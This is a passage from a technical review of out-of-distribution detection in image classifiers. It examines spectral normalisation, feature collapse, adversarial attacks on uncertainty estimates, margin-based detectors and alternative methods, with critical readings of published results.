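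The models rejected an input if the largest class probability was below 0.9. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar pictures rejected before and after the attack. The limit on the change was 0.016 for SVHN and 0.1 for NotMNIST, a set of printed letters. These limits apparently applied to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | SVHN, before | SVHN, after | NotMNIST, before | NotMNIST, after |
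|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 90 | 2 | 80 | 17 |
| DUE | 95 | 81 | 69 | 1 |
| DUQ | 100 | 72 | 98 | 78 |

In this situation a tight upper bound should help the defender. Changing each of 3,072 colour values by at most 0.016 moves a picture a Euclidean distance of at most 0.89. If the network stretched distances by a factor of at most 3.14, the attack could move the features by no more than 2.8, so an unfamiliar picture whose features lay 10 away from the training data would stay at least 7.2 away. SNGP's failure on SVHN shows that its constraint didn't provide this protection in practice. The attack may have moved the features a long way, or it may have raised the logits enough to outweigh the variance, which lowers SNGP's confidence only slightly. We can't tell which happened from the entropy and rejection rates that Zeng and colleagues report.

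DUE did much better on SVHN, possibly because it also caps batch normalisation, which SNGP does not. But when the researchers allowed changes twice and four times as large, DUE's rejection rate stayed between 80 and 82 per cent, while SNGP's fell to 0 and DUQ's to 4. A larger limit still allows every smaller change, so a competent attack can't do worse and would normally do better. The flat result suggests that the attack may have stalled, perhaps because DUE's predictions depend on random samples, and that a better attack could succeed.

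On NotMNIST, DUE rejected almost no inputs after the attack. The networks in this test were LeNet-5 models, which have no skip connections, so the lower bound for residual blocks doesn't apply to them.

The experiment didn't test SNGP or DUE without spectral normalisation, so it can't show whether the constraint made the attack harder, easier or neither. It also doesn't show how well either method detects ordinary adversarial inputs, which start from familiar pictures.

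*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) reports that small changes to unfamiliar inputs also quickly degraded DUQ's uncertainty on a ResNet-18. It adds that methods like DUQ are easier to attack than methods that average random predictions, because an attacker can alter the prediction and the uncertainty together with no trade-off between them. DUQ uses a gradient penalty, so this result does not test spectral normalisation either.

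*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) asserts that existing work on such attacks used only aleatoric uncertainty, apart from one earlier study by the same group. That overlooks Zeng and colleagues, but it does suggest that few studies go beyond aleatoric uncertainty. Standard comparisons of OOD detectors do not fill the gap either. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out that OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark suite, neglects adversarial examples.

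### Detecting attacks by their margin

The upper bound can support a detector if the score is the distance from the class boundary instead of the distance from the training data. Zhang and colleagues extend the margin guarantee in this way. Suppose an attack of size at most $\varepsilon$ changes the prediction. Before the attack, the original class led by at least $m$. Afterwards, the new class leads by some margin $\hat m$. The gap between the two logits has therefore changed by at least $m + \hat m$, and the bound limits that change to $\sqrt{2}\,K\varepsilon$, so

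$$\hat m \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,K\varepsilon - m \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,K\varepsilon .$$

A successful small attack must end close to the boundary. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt{2}\,K\varepsilon$ catches all such attacks, even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. With $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.42.

The rule also rejects clean pictures with small margins. On a CIFAR-10 network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, it rejected 10.5 per cent of clean pictures at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 31.5 per cent at 0.3 and 95 per cent at 1.0. Zhang and colleagues compare it with a detector that rejects pictures whose guaranteed radius is below $\varepsilon$, and that detector rejected 59 per cent at 0.3. The radius is $m/(\sqrt{2}\,K)$, so the two rules are algebraically identical and the difference must come from the constants or radii used.

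For ordinary pretrained networks, the provable $K$ is too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value by attacking each incoming picture themselves, within the same limit $\varepsilon$. In the simpler of their two detectors, the estimate cancels out. Let $q$ be the predicted class's lead at the incoming picture and $q'$ its lead after the defender's attack, which is negative if another class has overtaken it. The estimated threshold works out as $q - q'$, and the detector rejects the picture if

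$$q + q' \;\le\; q - q' , \qquad \text{that is, if } q' \le 0 .$$

The test therefore rejects a picture exactly when the defender's own attack makes another class score at least as high as the predicted one. This makes sense because if an attacker has pushed a picture across the decision boundary, a change of the same size can push it back. But the test also rejects every clean picture whose predicted class the defender's attack can change.

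On a standard VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, this detector caught all the attacks in the main test, but it rejected 29.5 per cent of clean pictures at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 92.7 per cent at 0.5. Results on ImageNet look better. With a vision transformer, the second detector caught every attack at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and rejected only 3.6 per cent of clean pictures. However, an attack of that size can change at most 650 of the 150,528 colour values in a standard ImageNet input by a single brightness level.

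Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detectors and sought the largest possible margin for the wrong class. None of these attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8 per cent did on ImageNet. The attacker did not directly try to make the defender's search fail, which is the obvious way to attack a detector that depends on it. Zhang and colleagues count between 63 and 83 per cent of the VGG-16 attacks as formally certified for the simpler detector, but checking the condition for certification requires the original picture, which a defender doesn't have.

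Training the VGG-16 on adversarial examples enlarged its margins and cut the second detector's false-alarm rate at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ from 93.6 to 32.2 per cent. But margin detectors of this kind cannot detect excessive invariance. If someone alters a 3 until people read it as a 5, and the network still classifies it as a 3 by a wide margin, the detector accepts it.

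## What other ways are there to prevent feature collapse?

The alternatives to spectral normalisation add a term to the training objective, build the network from layers that can't discard information, or take features from somewhere other than the last hidden layer. In the few direct comparisons, most do about as well as spectral normalisation, and many work without skip connections. None guarantees that unfamiliar pictures stay apart from familiar ones once a classifier has reduced thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features.

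| Approach | What it preserves | Main cost | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Pixel distance, if every α is below 1 | Training from scratch | Residual blocks of constant size |
| Gradient penalty: punish flat outputs | Sensitivity in one direction at each training input | Extra differentiation at every update | Any |
| Prototypes: compare features with trained reference vectors | No guarantee | One layer and two loss terms | Any |
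| Reconstruction: learn to redraw the input | Whatever redrawing the training pictures requires | A second network during training | Any |
| Contrastive training: learn to tell individual pictures apart | Differences between training pictures | A different training procedure | Any |
| Invertible network | All information, but not distance | Features as large as the input | Invertible layers |
| Orthogonal layers | Distance, if no layer has fewer outputs than inputs | Keeping the weights orthogonal | Special layers |
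| Earlier layer of a trained network | Whatever that layer still contains | A few passes through the training data | Any |
| Second network trained on varied pictures | Differences between kinds of picture | Running the second network | Any |

### A penalty on flat outputs

DUQ, the 2020 method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces softmax with one reference point per class, the centroid. For class $c$ it computes the score

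$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c\,h(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $e_c$ is the centroid, a vector of $n$ numbers, $W_c$ is a trained matrix and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The score is 1 at the centroid and approaches 0 far from it. DUQ predicts the class with the largest score and treats the input as unfamiliar if even that score is small. During training, each centroid follows a running average of its class's vectors $W_c\,h(x)$. The centroids would keep drifting apart, so the researchers also penalise large weights.

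This much doesn't stop the network from placing unfamiliar inputs on a centroid. DUQ therefore adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\|^2 - 1\right)^2 ,$$

where the gradient measures how fast the total score changes as the input changes. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1, and it grows if the total score becomes either steeper or flatter.

A one-dimensional example suggests why this helps. Suppose that there is one centroid, that $n$, $\sigma$ and $W_c$ all equal 1, and that a training input's feature is at distance $d$ from the centroid. The score then changes with the feature at a rate of $d\,e^{-d^2/2}$, which is about 0.1 at $d = 0.1$ and never exceeds 0.61. For the score to change with the input at a rate of 1, the feature extractor has to stretch small input changes by a factor of about 10 at $d = 0.1$ and at least 1.65 at any distance, so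 it can't be flat around the training data.

However, the protection is incomplete, because the penalty leaves the features free to collapse in directions perpendicular to the gradient and applies only at the training inputs. The penalty could not be zero everywhere, because ten scores between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 10, and a total that kept rising at a rate of 1 would soon exceed that limit.

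The penalty doesn't require skip connections, but each update takes more computation because the training program has to compute the gradient with respect to the input and then differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Zhang, Das and Kumar, 2024) describes the added computation as large, whereas spectral normalisation typically adds a few per cent. Such penalties can also make training unstable, according to *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022), which cites Mukhoti and colleagues on this point.

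### Prototypes instead of a Lipschitz constraint

Zhang and colleagues' DDAR keeps DUQ's centroids but drops the gradient penalty. It inserts a layer of 64 or 256 trainable vectors called prototypes. The layer computes the cosine similarity between the features and each prototype, applies an exponential function and passes the results to DUQ's scores. One extra loss term is meant to keep the prototypes different from one another, but the printed formula has the wrong sign and rewards similar ones. Another encourages the network to use several prototypes for each input.

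Their theoretical case is weak. They argue that a small Lipschitz constant causes collapse because it concentrates a function's outputs around their mean. This is a reason to avoid a small upper bound, but not a reason to avoid a lower bound. Their proof that the new layer preserves distance establishes only an upper bound, which even a constant function would satisfy. The layer also gives the feature vectors $z$ and $100z$ the same output, because the cosine ignores length.

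The table gives the reported AUROC figures. SVHN is the unfamiliar data for both CIFAR datasets, and CLINC is the test with out-of-scope chatbot requests.

| Method | Remedy for collapse | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None | 0.928 ± 0.005 | 0.763 ± 0.011 | 0.897 |
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | 0.939 ± 0.007 | 0.777 ± 0.026 | 0.917 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation | 0.940 ± 0.004 | 0.821 ± 0.019 | 0.969 |
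| DDU | Spectral normalisation | 0.936 ± 0.003 | 0.826 ± 0.009 | Not tested |
| MIR | Reconstruction | 0.912 ± 0.005 | 0.788 ± 0.011 | Not tested |
| DDAR, 256 prototypes | Prototypes | 0.949 ± 0.003 | 0.829 ± 0.008 | 0.969 |

DDAR leads SNGP by 0.009 on CIFAR-10, and the two are practically level on the other tests. DUQ matches SNGP on CIFAR-10 but does worse on the harder tasks. DDAR's lead is not convincing, because the methods differ in their output layers as well as in their remedies for collapse, Zhang and colleagues took some of the figures from earlier papers, and their description of the network is probably wrong. They say every method used the small residual network from the two-moons experiment, with 12 layers of 128 units, which could hardly reach the 96 per cent accuracy they report on CIFAR-10.

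### Objectives that keep more than the labels require

A reconstruction objective trains a second network, the decoder, to redraw each input from its features. Suppose the decoder has Lipschitz constant $M$ and redraws both $x$ and $x'$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|x - x'\| - 2\varepsilon}{M} .$$

If two pictures are 100 apart, the error is 10, and $M = 2$, then their features must be at least 40 apart. This lower bound doesn't depend on skip connections. It can hold even when there are fewer features than pixels, as long as the pictures lie near a surface of low enough dimension.

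Training makes $\varepsilon$ small only for pictures like those in the training set. The network may reconstruct an unfamiliar picture as something familiar, in which case the error is large and the bound is useless. The closest comparison with spectral normalisation is between MIR and DDU in the table above, because both fit one Gaussian per class to the features. MIR scored lower than DDU on both CIFAR datasets, and lower than softmax on CIFAR-10.

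In contrastive training, the network receives two altered copies of each picture and learns to give them similar features, while keeping the features of different pictures apart. This preserves details that the labels don't require, but not those that the alterations change. If the alterations vary the colours at random, the network learns to ignore colour. A supervised version also draws together the features of all pictures with the same label, so it preserves fewer of the details that the labels don't require.

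### Layers that cannot discard information

Behrmann and colleagues made residual networks invertible by keeping $\alpha$ below 1. Coupling layers achieve invertibility without a cap. They split the input into two halves and compute

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 + m(x_1).$$

Subtracting $m(y_1)$ from $y_2$ recovers $x_2$, whatever function $m$ is. But with $m(x_1) = 100x_1$, the layer maps the points (0, 0) and (1, −100) to (0, 0) and (1, 0), which reduces the distance between them from about 100 to 1. Invertible layers therefore keep all the information but can still move distant inputs close together.

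An invertible network's final vector also has to be as large as the input, so a CIFAR picture needs 3,072 numbers instead of 640. Each of DDU's covariance matrices would grow from 0.4 million entries to 9.4 million. Jacobsen and colleagues found that a classifier can ignore most of this vector.

Orthogonal layers are bi-Lipschitz by design. If a weight matrix satisfies $W^\top W = I$, then $\|Wx\| = \|x\|$ for every $x$, so the matrix preserves all distances without a skip connection. Haas and colleagues describe earlier work that uses a similar constraint, requiring every layer to be a Parseval tight frame. They list faster training and better resistance to attacks as benefits, but not better OOD detection.

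The nonlinear functions between the layers still shrink distances. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a fixed slope instead of replacing them with zero. With a slope of 0.5, each layer preserves at least half of every distance, and 12 layers preserve at least 0.00024 of it, the same worst case as 12 residual blocks with $\alpha = 0.5$. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't satisfy $W^\top W = I$, so such layers break this guarantee in image classifiers, just as they break the residual one.

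### Neural collapse and the choice of an earlier layer

In neural collapse, the features of each class's training examples converge to their class mean. This happens late in training, when the network already classifies almost all its training examples correctly but the loss is still falling. The output weights also line up with the class means, and the classifier comes to choose the class with the nearest mean.

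Neural collapse gives training examples of the same class the same features, whereas the harmful kind of feature collapse puts unfamiliar inputs among them. Either can occur without the other. If every example of class A has the features (0, 0) and every example of class B has (10, 0), neural collapse is complete, but an unfamiliar input with the features (5, 20) is easy to detect. Conversely, the projection onto the first coordinate leaves each class spread out along a line but moves the unfamiliar point (0, 100) onto class A. Complete neural collapse violates the lower Lipschitz bound, since different training pictures share the same features, but it need not harm detection.

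Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, use measures of neural collapse to find a suitable layer in a network that is already trained. For each layer they compute the share of the features' variance that lies within classes,

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_T)} ,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance around the class means and $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance around the overall mean. They treat a layer as collapsed if this share is below 0.2. Among the remaining layers, they choose the one where assigning each validation picture to the nearest class mean gives the highest accuracy. If the share is very close to 0.2, they combine the layers just before and after collapse.

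For example, suppose two equally large classes have means of 0 and 10, so the variance between classes is 25. If the variance within each class is 1, the share is 1/26, or 0.04, and the layer counts as collapsed. If the within-class variance is 9, the share is 9/34, or 0.26, and the layer remains a candidate.

Earlier layers usually output many values (131,072 per picture for the chosen layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10), so the method first projects them onto fewer dimensions. It then fits one Gaussian per class to detect unfamiliar inputs, as DDU does, and a new linear classifier to make predictions. The original network needs no retraining.

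Jimenez and Katzfuss also measured how spectral normalisation affects neural collapse. In a ResNet-50 with a cap of 3, the within-class share of variance stayed above 0.2 until the final layer. Without a cap it fell below 0.2 earlier, but several layers before that point had enough variance and were nearly as accurate as the final layer. The cap made the nearest-mean classifier less accurate in all but the last two layers. A cap of 3 therefore changes the features, though it rarely changes detection scores much. They suggest that it makes the network use more of its depth.

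Their evidence on OOD detection only weakly supports their claim to match or exceed methods that need retraining. The test used Dirty-MNIST as the familiar data and pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data. An ordinary ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.99, which stayed at 0.99 with either spectral normalisation or the earlier layer. The result for VGG-16, which has no skip connections, is more informative because its AUROC rose from 0.93 with the last hidden layer to 1.00 with the earlier one.

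The CIFAR-10 comparison covered only predictions for familiar pictures. Using the earlier layer reduced the calibration error of a wide residual network from 0.023 to 0.005, while spectral normalisation left it at 0.022. The new linear classifier may account for part of that gain, because the comparison didn't include the same kind of classifier fitted to the last hidden layer.

The selection rule can also fail because it uses only familiar pictures. A layer could keep a lot of variance within classes, for instance in brightness, but lose the information that distinguishes an unfamiliar object.

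### Do tight clusters help or harm detection?

Haas and colleagues tried to improve DDU by dividing each feature vector by its length before the output layer, both during and after training. This feature normalisation greatly accelerated neural collapse. They combined it with spectral normalisation and DDU's other network changes (leaky ReLUs, and average pooling in the downsampling skip connections). The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, averaged over 15 runs of a ResNet-18.

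| Network | Without feature normalisation | With feature normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.910 | 0.932 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.923 | 0.934 |
| DDU's other changes | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| Spectral normalisation and DDU's other changes | 0.912 | 0.938 |

Feature normalisation improved all four networks, by 0.011 to 0.055. Spectral normalisation produced gains of 0.013 and 0.023 in networks without feature normalisation, but a gain of 0.002 and a loss of 0.006 in networks with it. In the complete DDU network, the standard deviation between runs was 0.035 without feature normalisation and 0.010 with it. If the other networks without feature normalisation vary as much, the gains of 0.013 and 0.023 from spectral normalisation could easily be due to chance. Feature normalisation's gain of 0.026 in the complete network is nearly three times its standard error.

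These models trained for only 60 passes through the data. With feature normalisation, the complete network still scored higher than one trained for 350 passes without it (0.938 against 0.915), though its accuracy was slightly lower (92.7 against 93.5 per cent). A ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes with feature normalisation had a lower AUROC on SVHN than one trained for 350 passes without it (0.945 against 0.955), but a higher AUROC on CIFAR-100 (0.894 against 0.871).

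Feature normalisation violates the lower Lipschitz bound because it maps the feature vectors (1, 0) and (100, 0) to the same point, so its success is hard to explain by better distance preservation.

To test whether neural collapse caused the improvement, Haas and colleagues took 15 networks trained for 50 passes without feature normalisation and continued training each in two ways, once with the ordinary loss and once with a loss that directly minimised measures of neural collapse. After two more passes, AUROC had risen by an average of 0.038 with the second loss and 0.008 with the first. After five, nearly all the networks trained for neural collapse were doing worse than at their peak, and the researchers conclude that more neural collapse is not always better.

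*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports that forcing clusters to be compact makes unfamiliar data harder to detect. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which pulls each training example's features towards its class centre. The detector combined a Mahalanobis distance with two other scores. With CenterLoss, the ratio of between-class to within-class spread rose from 2.5 to 7.5, but the average AUROC on three kinds of unfamiliar data fell from 0.9483 to 0.9366.

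This comparison uses a single run of each version. Five runs with CenterLoss averaged 0.9337, with a standard deviation of 0.0085 and a best score of 0.9448, so the overall difference could be chance. The result for unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes is stronger, because the run without CenterLoss scored 0.9079, while the five runs with it averaged 0.8930 with a standard deviation of 0.0039. According to the paper's text, leaving SVHN out of the detector's own training lowered the score on SVHN, but in its results table the score rose from 0.9163 to 0.9222.

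The two findings are compatible because feature normalisation and CenterLoss are different interventions, and only CenterLoss explicitly pulls the features of a class together. Ray's detector also normalises features, but according to the printed algorithm it does so only after training, so the normalisation can't have caused neural collapse. The decline Haas and colleagues saw after five passes also fits the idea that compactness helps up to a point and then does harm.

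Whether tighter clusters help detection depends on where the unfamiliar inputs move. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 1 and an unfamiliar picture lies 3 from its centre. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 and the picture doesn't move, it is now 30 standard deviations away and easier to detect. But if training also pulls the picture in to a distance of 0.2, it is only 2 standard deviations away and harder to detect. Neither paper reports these movements. Measuring them in one network, with feature normalisation and CenterLoss each switched on and off, would test this explanation.

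### Networks trained on one kind of picture

Yang and colleagues, who proved that full compression removes the information that identifies inputs from another domain, also tested remedies on 11 single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images and photographs of food. They distinguished out-of-domain inputs, such as digits shown to a tissue classifier, from in-domain ones, such as a type of tissue left out of training. The table gives each detector's false-positive rate when its true-positive rate is 95 per cent, averaged over ten of the datasets. All the detectors measure an input's distance to nearby training examples in feature space. DINOv2 is a large network trained on many kinds of unlabelled pictures.

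| Features | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the single domain | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the single domain | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive training | 61.5% | 32.9% |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 2.5% |

Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 almost always detected images from outside the domain, but fine-tuning it on a single domain removed most of that ability. Contrastive training with labels didn't prevent this loss. DINOv2 without fine-tuning did poorly on unfamiliar classes within the domain, because it had not learned which differences separate them.

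The filter in the last row combines the two kinds of features. It rejects any picture that lies further from the training data in DINOv2's feature space than 99 per cent of the training pictures do, and passes the rest to the ordinary detector. This requires running a second network for every prediction. The filter also had a false-positive rate of 52.5 per cent on a dataset of rocks, which the averages leave out, because outliers in the training data, such as a photograph of a marble countertop, made the threshold too high. Lowering the threshold to the 98th percentile reduced the rate to 27.9 per cent.

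The paper's abstract wrongly gives a false-positive rate of 53 per cent for recognising digits as foreign. The detailed results show that this is the average over eight foreign datasets for a network trained on colon tissue, and that the rate for digits alone was 38.2 per cent.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* proposes preventing feature collapse by using a frozen copy of DINOv2 as a teacher during training. The method removes from the teacher's features the directions that separate the classes, and an auxiliary output trains the classifier's own features to reproduce what remains. The teacher and the auxiliary output aren't needed after training, so they don't slow down prediction. Over eight datasets, the method cut the out-of-domain false-positive rate of a ResNet-50 by 11.6 percentage points with a Mahalanobis detector and by 12.9 with nearest neighbours, without reducing accuracy.

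The paper attributes the original failure to features that vary almost only in the directions separating the classes, and describes neural collapse as the extreme case. Six of its eight datasets fit this description, because their effective number of feature directions was close to the number of classes. In the rock dataset, it was about 62 times the number of classes, so the theory predicts only mild collapse.

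But the severity of collapse does not predict which datasets are hard. Yang and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour detection with a fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an out-of-domain false-positive rate of 61.8 per cent on rocks, where collapse was mild, and 13.2 per cent on colon tissue, where it was severe. On food, where it was also severe, the rate was 62.7 per cent. Collapse may explain why the teacher helps on some datasets, but poor detection on rocks must have another cause, perhaps that the in-domain images vary so much.
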